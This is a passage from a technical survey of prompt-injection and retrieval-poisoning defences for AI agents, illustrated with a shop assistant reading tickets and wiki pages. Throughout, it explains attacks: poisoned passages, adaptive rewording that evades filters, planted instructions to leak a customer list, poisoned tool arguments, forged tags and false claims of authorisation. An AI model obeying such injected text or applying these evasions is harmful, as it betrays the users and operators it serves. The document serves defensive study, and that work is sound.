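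| Dataset | Attacker | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, TriShieldRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Fixed | 79% | 1% |
| Natural Questions | Adapted | 56% | 62% |
| HotpotQA | Fixed | 89% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | Adapted | 86% | 85% |

The ingest filter caused nearly all of the fall from 79% to 1%, so the fall is almost no evidence of how well provenance scoring works. The PoisonedRAG passages repeat the target question word for word, and the filter has a rule against this repetition. Every poisoned passage scored 0.5, exactly the threshold for blocking. When the adapted attacker stopped repeating the question and gave the passages ordinary titles, all 500 passed the filter, with no other change to their text.

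The remaining parts of the defence, the trust score and the vote, gave no protection. The trust score failed even though the experiment favoured it by labelling every planted passage "suspect" and treating ordinary passages as unknown, which gave the ordinary passages an advantage of 0.18. Mohanty and colleagues concede that this labelling is unrealistic, since an application that already knew which documents were hostile would not need the defence. A real attacker's page would more likely count as unknown, which would remove the ordinary passages' advantage.

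They then fixed the number of poisoned passages among the five that the models could read, again using Natural Questions and the adapted attack:

| Poisoned passages out of five | Attack success | Average agreement among the models | Questions on which a retry discarded a clean passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 0.94 | 11 |
| 1 | 13% | 0.92 | 6 |
| 2 | 42% | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.84 | 0 |
| 4 | 81% | 0.84 | 0 |
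| 5 | 99% | 0.96 | 0 |

The consistency term is meant to favour honest passages, on the assumption that they outnumber the planted ones. Mohanty and colleagues had expected it to work until half the passages were poisoned. On Natural Questions, however, poisoned passages began to score higher on consistency than clean ones when they made up about 21% of the passages. Passages written to support the same false claim share more vocabulary than honest passages by different authors, so even two of them can raise each other's consistency scores.

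The limit was 0.25 on HotpotQA and 0.56 on MS MARCO, a collection of short web passages that share a lot of boilerplate. A formula for predicting the limit from word overlap failed on MS MARCO, so developers would have to measure it on their own documents. Attacks can still succeed below the limit. With one poisoned passage in five, they succeeded 13% of the time, compared with an error rate of 2% when none were poisoned.

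The vote fails for much the same reason as the consistency term. The three models come from different companies, but they all read the same passages. When all five passages were poisoned, the models agreed more than at any other point in the test, and the attack succeeded 99% of the time. Their agreement showed only that the passages were consistent with one another, so another layer that reads the same passages may add little protection.

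It is less clear why the full system did worse than no defence on Natural Questions. When the models disagree, TriShieldRAG discards the least trusted third of the passages and tries again, and Mohanty and colleagues argue that these are now the clean ones. The last column of the table fits this explanation poorly, because with three or more poisoned passages the retry never discarded a clean one. The full system also did not do worse than no defence on HotpotQA, so it is safer to conclude only that the two remaining layers were useless against this attacker.

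### False facts and hostile instructions

Unlike a planted false fact, a hostile instruction may have nothing to do with the user's question. PoisonedRAG and the tests of TriShieldRAG both plant false facts. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) state that the planted passages in *TRIS*, a later defence, also contain a false fact and not an instruction.

Some of the findings should apply to both hostile instructions and false facts. A provenance score ignores what a passage says, so it treats the two alike when they come from the same unknown page. Both also have to be retrieved before they can do harm. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) present two methods for stopping hostile documents at retrieval. RAGPart splits each document into fragments and averages their embeddings, which dilutes any text added to attract the search system. RAGMask hides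 parts of a document in turn and removes those that contribute too much to its match with the query. The researchers count an attack as successful if any hostile document is retrieved, whatever it contains, and report that both methods lower the success rate.

Comparing passages with one another is less useful against hostile instructions than against false facts. If other pages state the true refund period, an attacker may need several copies of a false one to override them. But a legitimate page is unlikely to contradict an instruction to email the customer list to an outside address, as in goal (a), so one hostile passage may be enough. The limit of 0.21 was measured on false facts, so it is not evidence that a smaller share of hostile instructions is safe.

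### Answering from each passage separately

If the model reads all the passages together, one hostile passage can affect how it uses the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, avoid this by having the model answer from each passage separately. Their system, RobustRAG, then combines the answers:

1. The model answers the question once for each passage, or says that it does not know.
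2. The software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword. Repeating a word within one answer does not raise its count.
3. It discards keywords with low counts.
4. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the passages.

A single hostile passage can add at most one to any keyword's count. With the default settings and six or more usable answers, a keyword must appear in at least two of them to survive, so one passage cannot introduce a new keyword by itself, though it can when there are five or fewer usable answers. Another version of RobustRAG combines the model's probabilities for each next token, which similarly limits how much one passage can change.

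These limits make it possible to prove that some answers are safe. In a simple vote, if the winning answer leads by more votes than there are hostile passages, nothing written in those passages can change the result. For keywords, the software can work out every set that might survive an attack and check the answer each set produces. On the RealtimeQA dataset with the Mistral 7B model, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack. For 38% of questions, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee a correct answer whatever the attacker wrote in one of the ten passages, even if the attacker knew the whole system.

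RobustRAG was also tested against injected instructions, using two small models from 2023. Without a defence, the models gave the attacker's chosen answer in 66–100% of cases, depending on the model and task. With RobustRAG, the rate was never above 15%, but answering took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long.

Keywords lose much of the detail needed for longer answers. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses the separate answer from each passage only to choose which passages to keep. A small model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the software finds the largest set of passages whose answers do not contradict one another. If three passages give a refund period of 30 days and two give 90, it keeps the three. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked passages. The main model then reads the chosen passages together and answers.

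When there are more than about 20 passages, finding the largest set takes too long, so ReliabilityRAG instead draws small samples, favouring higher-ranked passages, and compares the resulting answers.

Shen and colleagues injected instructions into one of ten passages. With GPT-4o-mini on 500 Natural Questions queries, accuracy was:

| System | No attack | Hostile passage ranked first | Hostile passage ranked last |
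|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

ReliabilityRAG treats a document's search rank as a sign of trustworthiness. Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent two decades learning to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. That may be reasonable for web search, but a shop's wiki search probably ranks pages only by how well they match the query, which an attacker can influence. Even in the experiments, a relevance model reordered Google's results, and the researchers chose the hostile passage's rank. The tests therefore measure what happens at a given rank, but not how hard it is for an attacker to reach it. Xiang and colleagues avoid using rank because they think attackers can manipulate it.

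These results are the most relevant in this section to prompt injection, but they cover only attacks that change an answer. An agent can do harm while answering correctly. For example, a wiki page could state the true refund period and also contain an instruction to send out the customer list. The answer from that page would agree with the answers from other pages, so ReliabilityRAG could keep the page and pass the instruction to the main model. Its theoretical guarantee assumes that a hostile passage usually produces a contradictory answer, which is not true in this case.

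RobustRAG would pass only keywords to the final model, so the instruction would be much less likely to reach it intact. The models that read the separate passages would still see the instruction, so they should have no access to tools. Otherwise, one of them could carry out the instruction before the software compares any answers.

Isolation also suits only some questions. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that it requires many passages that can each answer the question alone, and a separate model call for each. Shen and colleagues found that only 19–31% of the passages retrieved for their three question-answering datasets contained the correct answer word for word. Xiang and colleagues leave for future work questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. When a user asks for a summary of one ticket, the system has no other passages to compare it with.

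### Filtering groups of similar passages

TriShieldRAG treats agreement between passages as a good sign. Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, treat very close agreement as suspicious, because passages written for the same attack tend to resemble one another. GuardRAG retrieves ten passages instead of five, removes near-duplicates and groups the rest by the similarity of their embeddings. It scores each group of at least three passages:

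suspicion = relevance × log(size + 1) / spread

Spread is the average distance of the passages from the centre of their group. GuardRAG removes the group with the highest score and gives the remaining passages to the model. It needs no extra calls to a language model.

Jiao and colleagues compared it with the isolation designs on HotpotQA, giving every system the same ten passages. They used the fixed PoisonedRAG attack and the Llama 2 13B model.

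| Defence | Attack success, 3 poisoned | Accuracy, 3 poisoned | Attack success, 5 poisoned | Accuracy, 5 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 26% | 77% | 30% |
| RobustRAG | 33% | 66% | 62% | 38% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 18% | 78% | 48% | 54% |
| GuardRAG | 3% | 86% | 6% | 88% |

Poisoning five of ten passages is a hard test for RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG, since both need the honest passages to outnumber the hostile ones. It suits GuardRAG much better, because GuardRAG works by finding a group of hostile passages. When an attacker used feedback from GuardRAG to make the passages less alike, the attack succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% for the same attack on an undefended system. That is still a large reduction, but 23% is well above the 6% in the table.

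GuardRAG would probably miss a single page containing a hostile instruction, because it never removes a group of fewer than three passages. It can also delete legitimate passages that agree with each other. When Jiao and colleagues added paraphrases of correct passages, without any attack, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%. The same could happen with a company wiki in which several pages repeat the refund policy.

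Bin Munir and colleagues make nearly the opposite assumption in their system, TRIS. It sorts the passages into three groups and keeps the largest. It then drops any passage that opens with text very close to the user's question. In an optional third check, a language model answers the question from memory, and TRIS drops passages that strongly contradict that answer.

On Natural Questions, the first two checks cut the fixed attack's success rate from 67% to 3%. As with TriShieldRAG, most of the drop came from spotting the copied question, which alone cut the rate to 4%. When the attacker paraphrased the question, the attack succeeded 45% of the time without a defence, 32% with two checks and 15% with all three. The third check also raised accuracy from 43% to 61%, but it added 16–19 seconds per question.

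The memory check can help only if the model learned the answer during training. Bin Munir and colleagues tested the check on ten questions about events after the model's training, and it kept every passage. A model usually won't have learned a shop's refund period either. An instruction to send an email is also not a statement that a model can compare with what it has learned.

Bin Munir and colleagues also retested two rival systems with better settings. RobustRAG's attack success rate on Natural Questions was 6.7%, and TrustRAG, another filter that groups passages and queries a model, did about as well as TRIS against paraphrased attacks. Each test had only 30 questions, so small differences mean little. The team withdrew its claim that TRIS resists adaptive attacks better than TrustRAG.

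### Searching only trusted sources

A document's source may be more useful for limiting what the application searches than as one term in a score. Mohanty and colleagues propose filtering by source before comparing passages, limiting how many passages can come from one source and using cryptographic signatures to prove a document's origin. They have not tested these ideas.

The shop could answer refund questions using only pages that its two managers can edit. A stranger could then plant a false fact or an instruction only by getting a manager to copy it or by gaining access to an account. But the assistant could not use a correct answer that exists only on another page, which a developer could measure as a loss of benign utility.

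A low provenance score cannot keep the ticket's text away from the model. The employee asked for the ticket by number, so it isn't ranked against other documents, and dropping it would make the task impossible. However, software that checks the assistant's next tool call can still use the record that an outsider wrote the ticket.

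## What does checking a tool's response against a schema prevent?

The shop's assistant has to read the ticket, but software can first check the ticket's fields against a schema and reject it if any field breaks the schema's rules. Ordinary code does this check, so an attacker cannot get an invalid ticket accepted by writing instructions in it.

### A ticket and its schema

Suppose the ticket tool returns this response:

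```json
{
  "id": 4821,
  "status": "open",
  "opened": "2026-03-03",
  "body": "The kettle arrived broken. Can I have a refund?"
}
```

The developer's schema might have these rules:

| Field | Rule | Example of a rejected value |
|---|---|---|
| id | An integer | "4821, see note" |
| status | open, pending or closed | "urgent" |
| opened | A date in the form year-month-day | "last Tuesday" |
| body | Text of up to 2,000 characters | A text of 5,000 characters |
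| Anything else | Not allowed | A field called "note" |

An injected sentence in the id, status or date field would fail validation. The body has to accept any text, because customers can write about any problem. A length limit helps little, since an instruction to email the customer list fits in one sentence.

In the shop, the ticket system fills in the id, status and date, so a customer cannot put an instruction in those fields. Validation prevents more when outsiders fill in fields with a narrow format, such as an order number on a web form, or when the tool is faulty or someone has tampered with it.

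The protection also depends on how the developer sets up the schema and the validator. JSON Schema, the usual language for writing schemas, allows undeclared fields unless the developer forbids them, and many validators don't enforce date formats by default.

### What MCP provides

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has supported structured tool output since June 2025, according to its *Key Changes* (2025). Under *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, a tool result can have a text part and a JSON part, and a tool may declare an output schema. If it does, the server must return JSON that matches the schema, and the client, the part of the application that talks to the server, "should" validate it. The specification also recommends, for security, that clients validate results before passing them to the model, but a client can comply without following either recommendation.

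The server writes the output schema, so validating against it confirms only that the server's output matches the server's own description. The specification's sample weather tool has two numeric fields, but its description of the conditions can be any string, and the schema allows extra fields. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July 2026 revision also now allows the JSON part of a response to be any JSON value, including a single string. A developer who wants to keep free text away from the model therefore has to write a stricter schema than the server's.

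The schema also leaves the text part of a response unchecked. It covers only the JSON part, although the specification recommends that servers repeat the JSON as text for older clients. *Structured Content vs Content*, a June 2026 survey of 19 open-source clients, found that 10 gave the model only the text part, so the model never reads the data that the schema describes. Four preferred the JSON, and the other five passed on both when both were present. *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, a user's report of tests on closed products in August, found that Claude Code and the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps preferred the JSON, while the code editor Cursor dropped it.

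Tool responses often have no JSON part to validate. A companion survey, *MCP tool results · server-side field-emission survey*, found that only three of 22 popular servers sent one. Another server declared output schemas in its code but removed them before sending. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that agent frameworks add MCP responses to the model's context word for word, without checking them.

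Error messages are free text as well, and the specification recommends giving them to the model so that it can correct a failed call. A careful client could build the model's input from the validated JSON alone, discard the server's text and replace error messages with fixed codes. These measures would not make the ticket's body safe, and they would leave the model with less information for correcting a failed call.

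### Separating the reader from the actor

The application can keep the body away from the model that chooses actions instead of trying to clean it. The programmer Simon Willison proposed this in 2023 as the Dual LLM pattern. A quarantined model with no tools reads the untrusted text, while a privileged model has the tools and never reads that text. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can pass along by name without seeing its contents. For example, the privileged model can tell the software to show the employee "summary 1".

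An injected instruction can still take over the quarantined model, which cannot call any tools but does choose what goes into the variable. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of agent designs, describes a quarantined model that drafts a reply to an email. Under injection, the model copies the user's notes into the draft and the agent sends it, so the attacker gets the notes without adding a tool call.

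The pattern also fails if the privileged model reads the quarantined model's prose. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, includes a version where the quarantined model summarises each tool response and the privileged model reads the summary. An attacker who controls the summary can pass text to the privileged model, much as they can with the paraphrasing defences.

With strictly opaque variables, the privileged model cannot base a decision on anything in the untrusted text. It could forward a ticket's summary to the employee, but could not handle a request for a refund differently from a request for a delivery date.

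### Passing numbers and choices instead of text

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, let some information cross from the quarantined model to the privileged one, as long as it is not free text. They permit four data types:

| Type | Possible use in the shop | Why they consider it safe |
|---|---|---|
| Integer | Order number | An instruction needs some free text, and an integer has none |
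| Floating-point number | Price | It is also purely numeric |
| Boolean | Whether the customer wants a refund | It has only two possible values, like 0 and 1 |
| Multiple choice | Refund, delivery or warranty | The developer has vetted every option, and the attacker cannot add one |

The quarantined model can return several such values together in what Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. The system enforces the handoff's form using a setting from model providers that forces a model's output to fit a schema. Opaque variables can still carry text that the privileged model doesn't need to read.

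Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists because a long list of numbers could encode a message for the privileged model to decode. A single very long integer could also encode a message, so a developer should probably set a range for each number too. Multiple-choice options must come from a trusted source, because a list of products taken from an outside seller's website could contain an injection in a product's name.

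In the shop, the quarantined model could read the ticket and return "refund". The privileged model would then send the refund policy to the address in the customer's account. An attacker with goal (a) wants the customer list but can't phrase that request in the handoff. At worst, the ticket could make the privileged model choose the wrong policy.

Goal (b) is harder to prevent. If the refund period is passed as an integer, 90 passes the schema check just as 30 does. The quarantined model's summary for the employee could also be false, because the attacker may have influenced every word.

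### Three case studies

Jacob and colleagues built a conventional agent and a separated one for each of three jobs:

| Agent | Model | Utility, conventional | Utility, separated | Attack success, conventional | Attack success, separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar scheduling | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

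The shopping agent had to find and buy products matching 500 requests in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. The attacker tried to stop the agent from buying the right product by planting an instruction in one review. In the separated version, the quarantined model scored each review from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supported the product. The privileged model received the median of each score and the number of reviews.

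This attacker wanted to influence a choice, which scores can do. The planted text told the agent to leave the page, which the quarantined model could not do. An adaptive attacker would ask for a low score instead, or post many bad reviews. The median limits the effect of one review, but the types alone do not guarantee that this attack fails. The 0% is therefore weaker evidence here than in the other two cases, where the attacker wanted private data or an extra file.

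The scheduling agent exchanged emails with another person to find a meeting time. Jacob and colleagues simulated 100 such pairs and had the other person in each ask for the user's private calendar entries. The quarantined model could pass on only a list of time slots from a fixed set, so the request never reached the model that could read the calendar.

The agent copied the meeting description from an opaque variable into the calendar. An agent that later read the calendar would see the description as ordinary text, including any instruction the attacker had put in it. The experiment covered one meeting per pair and did not test this case. To prevent it, the software would have to record that an outsider wrote the description.

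The bug-fixing agent worked on 180 real bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a standard coding benchmark. The attacker added to each bug report a request for an unrelated file. The handoff had to describe the problem without words, using a category from a list of about 50, the expected size of the fix, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each given as a file number, line numbers and a role.

A planning model used the handoff and a clean copy of the code to write three plans. A quarantined judge, which could read the bug report, compared the plans and returned only the number of the best one. The privileged model then fixed the bug using the handoff and the chosen plan.

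With this design, the agent fixed about a third fewer bugs. Jacob and colleagues attribute the drop to losing the explanations in bug reports, which a list of line numbers cannot convey. They also needed a lot of trial and error to find a workable handoff. An assistant that has to answer an unusual complaint or follow a customer's delivery directions would have the same difficulty, because none of the options will fit a request the developer did not foresee.

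Jacob and colleagues measured utility only without an attack, so the table does not show how well the agents would work on hostile input. A hijacked quarantined model could still return a useless handoff and cause the task to fail. Jacob and colleagues do not count misleading but valid values as prompt injection, and their method does not prevent such values.

### Asking a model to extract the data

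Writing a schema or handoff for every tool takes work. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, by Yu, Cheng and Liu, instead has the model work out the expected format for each call. Their system relies on tools often returning more than the agent needs. An agent that needs one email address may receive a whole contact record, including a comments field that an attacker could write to.

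The main component, ParseData, works in three steps:

1. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software asks the model what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. For an age, the answer might be a number from 0 to 120.
2. The software runs the tool.
3. The model extracts the smallest set of data that meets the description, and only that goes back to the agent.

When the agent needs a long text, such as an email to summarise, extraction may leave the injection in. A second component, CheckTool, gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool. If it does, the software either rejects the text or asks the model to delete the part that triggered the call.

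Yu and colleagues tested the defence on AgentDojo. The table shows the results for ParseData followed by CheckTool, under the strongest of the benchmark's three stock attacks they tried:

| Model | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | None | 61.9% | 56.3% | 26.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Parsing and checking | 48.5% | 52.4% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | None | 49.5% | 35.1% | 22.2% |
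| Llama 3.1 70B | Parsing and checking | 28.9% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | None | 83.5% | 66.0% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | Parsing and checking | 45.4% | 47.4% | 0.1% |

The attack success rates are very low, but Qwen3 lost almost half its benign utility. Yu and colleagues describe the defence's utility under attack as comparable or superior to that of other methods. In their results for this attack, however, the defence beat only a blocking classifier on each model, and the undefended agents completed more tasks.

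ParseData alone reduced benign utility less. With Qwen3, benign utility was 63.9%, and it rose to 72.2% when the parser could also read the whole conversation. With Llama, the extra context lowered it from 38.1% to 25.8%. CheckTool often misclassified ordinary data as a trigger and deleted something the agent needed, especially with models that reasoned at length.

The parser is a language model that reads the attacker's text, so it does not provide the guarantee that a check in ordinary code would. Yu and colleagues did not test it against an adaptive attacker. A developer could reduce the risk by also validating the extracted value in code, at least when the value is a date or an email address.

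### Valid values chosen by the attacker

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their defence misses a simple case. A user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor, and the planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address passes the parser's check because it is in the required format, so the agent calls the payment tool with the attacker as the recipient.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) call this parameter poisoning in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*. They built 144 test cases on AgentDojo in which the attacker tries to change an argument, such as a recipient, location or amount, but not the action. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 93.1% of cases on Qwen3.6 27B and 57.6% on GPT-4o.

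A wrong account number can have the right number of digits and even a correct check digit. A schema could reject a refund period of 90 days if the developer set a maximum of 60, but it would accept an incorrect value of 45. To detect such errors, the software must track where values came from or compare them with a trusted record.

Wang and colleagues' defence, AuthorityFlow, checks where a value comes from. Before the agent proposes a value, a model uses the user's request to determine which sources may supply which facts. For instance, a stored payee record may supply an account number, but a note on an old transaction may not. When the agent proposes a call, the system traces each important argument to the text that supports it and blocks the call if that text's source may not supply that fact.

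With Qwen3.6, this reduced attack success to 9.0%, but it also lowered benign utility from 90.3% to 82.6%. Blocking prevents the harm but leaves the user's task unfinished, and utility under attack was only 27.1%. Utility under attack rose to 58.3% when another component proposed a corrected value and the system checked it again.

The right source for a value depends on the task. An invoice may supply the account number if the user says "pay the attached invoice", but perhaps not if the user says "pay our usual supplier". A fixed schema cannot express this difference, since both requests use the same account number field.

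*CapLite* (2026) describes a stricter system for small models. It extracts typed values from tool responses, but accepts a recipient, account or other consequential argument only if that exact value appears in the user's request. This would block a planted address, but also the customer's real address from the shop unless the employee typed it. The body of a message remains free text, so a false refund period could still pass.

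The attacker can also supply a false reason for a wrong value. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes a buyer who claims that store policy entitles them to $1,074.99, when the order record authorises $899.99. Both are valid amounts, and the claim need not contain an instruction. Zhang and colleagues count it as injection because the user told the agent to take the amount from the order record and the buyer has no authority over the amount.

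They tested 90 cases of this kind on five models. Checking calls against a tool policy reduced the attack success rate only from 17.0% to 15.4%, because the agent usually called the expected tools and only the values were wrong. The undefended rate is much lower than in Wang and colleagues' tests, perhaps because every request named the source the agent should rely on, though the models and attacks also differed.

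### Schemas that change after approval

A tool also has an input schema, which lists the arguments it accepts. An update can let a tool do more than it could when the user approved it. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of Desktop Commander, an MCP server that runs commands on the user's computer. One release accepted a command and a time limit. The next also let the agent choose which shell, or command interpreter, would run the command. Every old call still worked, but a safety rule written for one shell might not hold in another.

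Let [S] be the calls that the old schema accepts and [S′] those that the new one accepts. An update is compatible if [S] ⊆ [S′], meaning that every old call remains valid. Ameur and colleagues want to know whether authority has grown, so they check the opposite direction:

π(S′) ⊆ π(S)

Here π(S) is the set of values that the important arguments can take in calls that S accepts, including a declared default when the agent omits an argument. The important arguments are those that determine the target of an action, where data goes, on whose behalf the tool acts or how it runs. By default, SchemaCaps treats every argument as important. If the new schema allows a new value, or SchemaCaps cannot determine whether it does, SchemaCaps suspends the tool and asks the user to approve it again.

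Ameur and colleagues examined 604 releases of 39 public MCP servers, published between January 2025 and September 2026. They found 580 compatible changes to input schemas, and 412 of these allowed something new. Many were harmless, such as a new page limit, but at least 76 added or widened an argument that carried real authority. Most of those came from a few servers.

The rules they compared would have asked for approval this often:

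| Rule | When it asks | Requests for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | An old call might stop working | 617 |
| SchemaCaps | The new schema might allow something new | 645 |
| Pin the input schema | The input schema changes at all | 1,197 |
| Pin the whole definition | The schema, title or description changes | 2,004 |

Compatibility triggers slightly fewer approval requests than SchemaCaps but would have accepted all 412 widening changes without one. Ameur and colleagues also examined eight MCP clients and scanners and found none that requested new approval when an input schema widened, although they could not determine how two of them behaved. Some defences check schemas only once. The scanner in Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues' *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on MCP applications, reads each tool's schema at registration and does not scan later changes.

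SchemaCaps cannot detect a server that changes its behaviour but keeps the same schema. In a staged test, that attack defeated every rule. SchemaCaps also does not cover output schemas. If a server changed the ticket's status from a fixed list to free text, a client using the server's latest schema would start accepting sentences in that field. The shop could avoid this by validating against its own saved copy of the schema, but its assistant would then reject tickets with any legitimate new status the server added.

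## Does tagging text as untrusted make the model treat it as data?

Even after schema validation, the body of the ticket is free text that the shop's assistant has to read. The software can first mark that text as data with an untrusted-field tag. The tag is more text in the prompt, so it works only if the model treats the tagged text as data. An enforced trust label stays in the surrounding software, which can use it to block a tool call whatever the model does.

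### Three ways to mark a ticket

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, describe three kinds of tag that they developed or tested at Microsoft. In each case, the developer's instructions explain the tag and tell the model not to obey anything in the tagged text. Here is one line of the ticket in each form:

| Form | What the model reads |
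|---|---|
| No tag | `The kettle arrived broken.` |
| Delimiters | `<<The kettle arrived broken.>>` |
| Datamarking | `The^kettle^arrived^broken.` |
| Encoding | `VGhlIGtldHRsZSBhcnJpdmVkIGJyb2tlbi4=` |

Delimiters mark only the start and end of the text. Datamarking replaces every space with a symbol, so the text's source is marked even in the middle of a long document. The encoding in the last row is base64, a standard way of writing any data in 64 plain characters. It makes the ticket look unlike anything else in the prompt, but it isn't encryption. The model has to decode the text to use it, which makes an injected instruction as readable to the model as the rest.

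A related technique is prompt repetition, or sandwiching. The software leaves the ticket unchanged and repeats the employee's request after each tool response, so the attacker's text is not the last instruction the model reads. This is easy to add, but it gives the model no reason to reject the attacker's instruction, so the model could write the summary the employee wants and also send out the customer list.

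### The results from 2024

Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each containing an injected instruction for the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. They tested text-davinci-003, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents with no defence, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. A warning not to take instructions from the document barely helped. Adding delimiters to the warning cut the rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1% and encoding cut it to zero. When the task was answering questions, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. The datamarking rate on that task was lower for the other two models, at 1.0% for GPT-4 and zero for text-davinci-003.

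Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four standard language benchmarks. Encoding lowered it sharply because the model made decoding mistakes, but GPT-4 performed well with encoded text on most tasks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advise against using delimiters alone.

They counted an attack as successful only if it took over the whole reply. If the model summarised the document and also mentioned the keyword, they counted the attack as a failure. They report the same trends under a looser definition, but the strict one suits agents poorly. An attacker who wants the customer list gains nothing by spoiling the employee's summary, and an attack that leaves the user's task intact is harder to notice.

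The attacks were also all variations on one crude demand, and spotlighting helped much less against Pai's subtler injections. The form of the tag may explain part of the difference, since Pai used delimiters, which are weaker than datamarking or encoding. Pai's result is therefore little evidence about those two forms. It is also uncertain, because Pai calculates that reliably detecting an effect of that size would take 247 tasks, about twice as many as the benchmark has.

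Hines and colleagues also tried adding a few examples of attacks, with the right responses, to the prompt. This cut the attack success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 5%, but they distrust the result because the examples resembled the attacks in the test. The same doubt applies to any defence whose developers tune and test it on the same attacks.

### Why the same tag works in one case and fails in another

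Hines and colleagues say they do not clearly understand why spotlighting helps. They guess that marking shifts the text into a different region of the model's internal representations, where the model is less likely to confuse it with the developer's instructions. They compare it to early telephone networks, which sent control tones and voices down the same wire at different frequencies. That prevented accidental interference, but people who learned to imitate the tones could make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies solved the problem by moving the control signals to a separate channel, which current language models don't have.

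If this guess is right, the effect of a tag should depend heavily on the model. A model that follows instructions closely may be better at following both the developer's sentence about the tag and the attacker's instructions. Shi, Lin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) report in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that models with better instruction-following were in some cases easier to attack.

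The effect of banning the assistant from following instructions in tagged text also depends on the task. The assistant can summarise a ticket without obeying anything in it, so the ban does no harm there. But if the employee says "deal with this ticket", the assistant may have to carry out a customer's request, such as sending a receipt to an accountant, and an attacker's request would carry the same tag. A developer can soften the ban, but then the model has to work out which requests are legitimate without any help from the tag. The benchmarks that Hines and colleagues used to measure accuracy contain no such tasks, so they would not show whether the ban interferes with legitimate requests.

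An attacker can also try to forge the tag. If the delimiters are fixed, anyone who learns them can put a false end marker in a ticket, and the words after it will seem to be outside the untrusted text. Hines and colleagues advise developers to assume that attackers have read the whole prompt, and to choose a new random marker for every request. If the software picks each of the marker's k characters at random from a set of N, an attacker has a 1 in N^k chance of guessing it, or 1 in 3.2 million for five characters from a set of 20. The software should also place markers at random points, because text without spaces would get none if they were placed only at spaces.

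Random markers are impractical to forge, but the model still reads the attacker's words. A ticket could claim that the head of support has already approved an export of the customer list. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that differ only in their safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than the earlier Claude Opus 5. That finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not a test of injections, but an attacker can make such claims too.

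Nor does a tag help when a wiki page simply states a false refund period, as in goal (b).

### Training the model to respect the boundary

Without training on the tag, the model relies on the developer's instruction explaining it, which competes with the attacker's instructions. Training can teach the model what the tag means, so that it no longer depends on that explanation.

StruQ, published in 2024 by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, combines training with a filter. The software reserves certain markers for separating instructions from data and deletes any copies of them from the untrusted text, so an attacker cannot forge the boundary. The researchers train the model on ordinary tasks, some with an extra instruction planted in the data. For those, the correct answer responds only to the real task. Because the filter is ordinary code, it can guarantee that the exact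 markers do not appear in the data, but not that the model will ignore an instruction there.

StruQ was much weaker against attacks that searched automatically for effective wording. Its successor, SecAlign, which Berkeley researchers developed with colleagues at Meta, gives the model a wrong answer to avoid as well as a right one to imitate. For each prompt x with a planted instruction, the training data holds a good response g, which does the user's task, and a bad response b, which obeys the injection. Training minimises

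L = −log σ( β × [ log(π(g|x) / π₀(g|x)) − log(π(b|x) / π₀(b|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability the model assigns to a response, π₀ is the probability it assigned before this training, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. Both ratios start at 1, which gives a loss of 0.69, and the loss falls as the good response becomes more likely relative to the bad one. In 2025 the team released Meta SecAlign, a pair of Llama models trained this way, with weights that anyone can download. Their message format has a separate role for untrusted input, alongside the developer and user roles.

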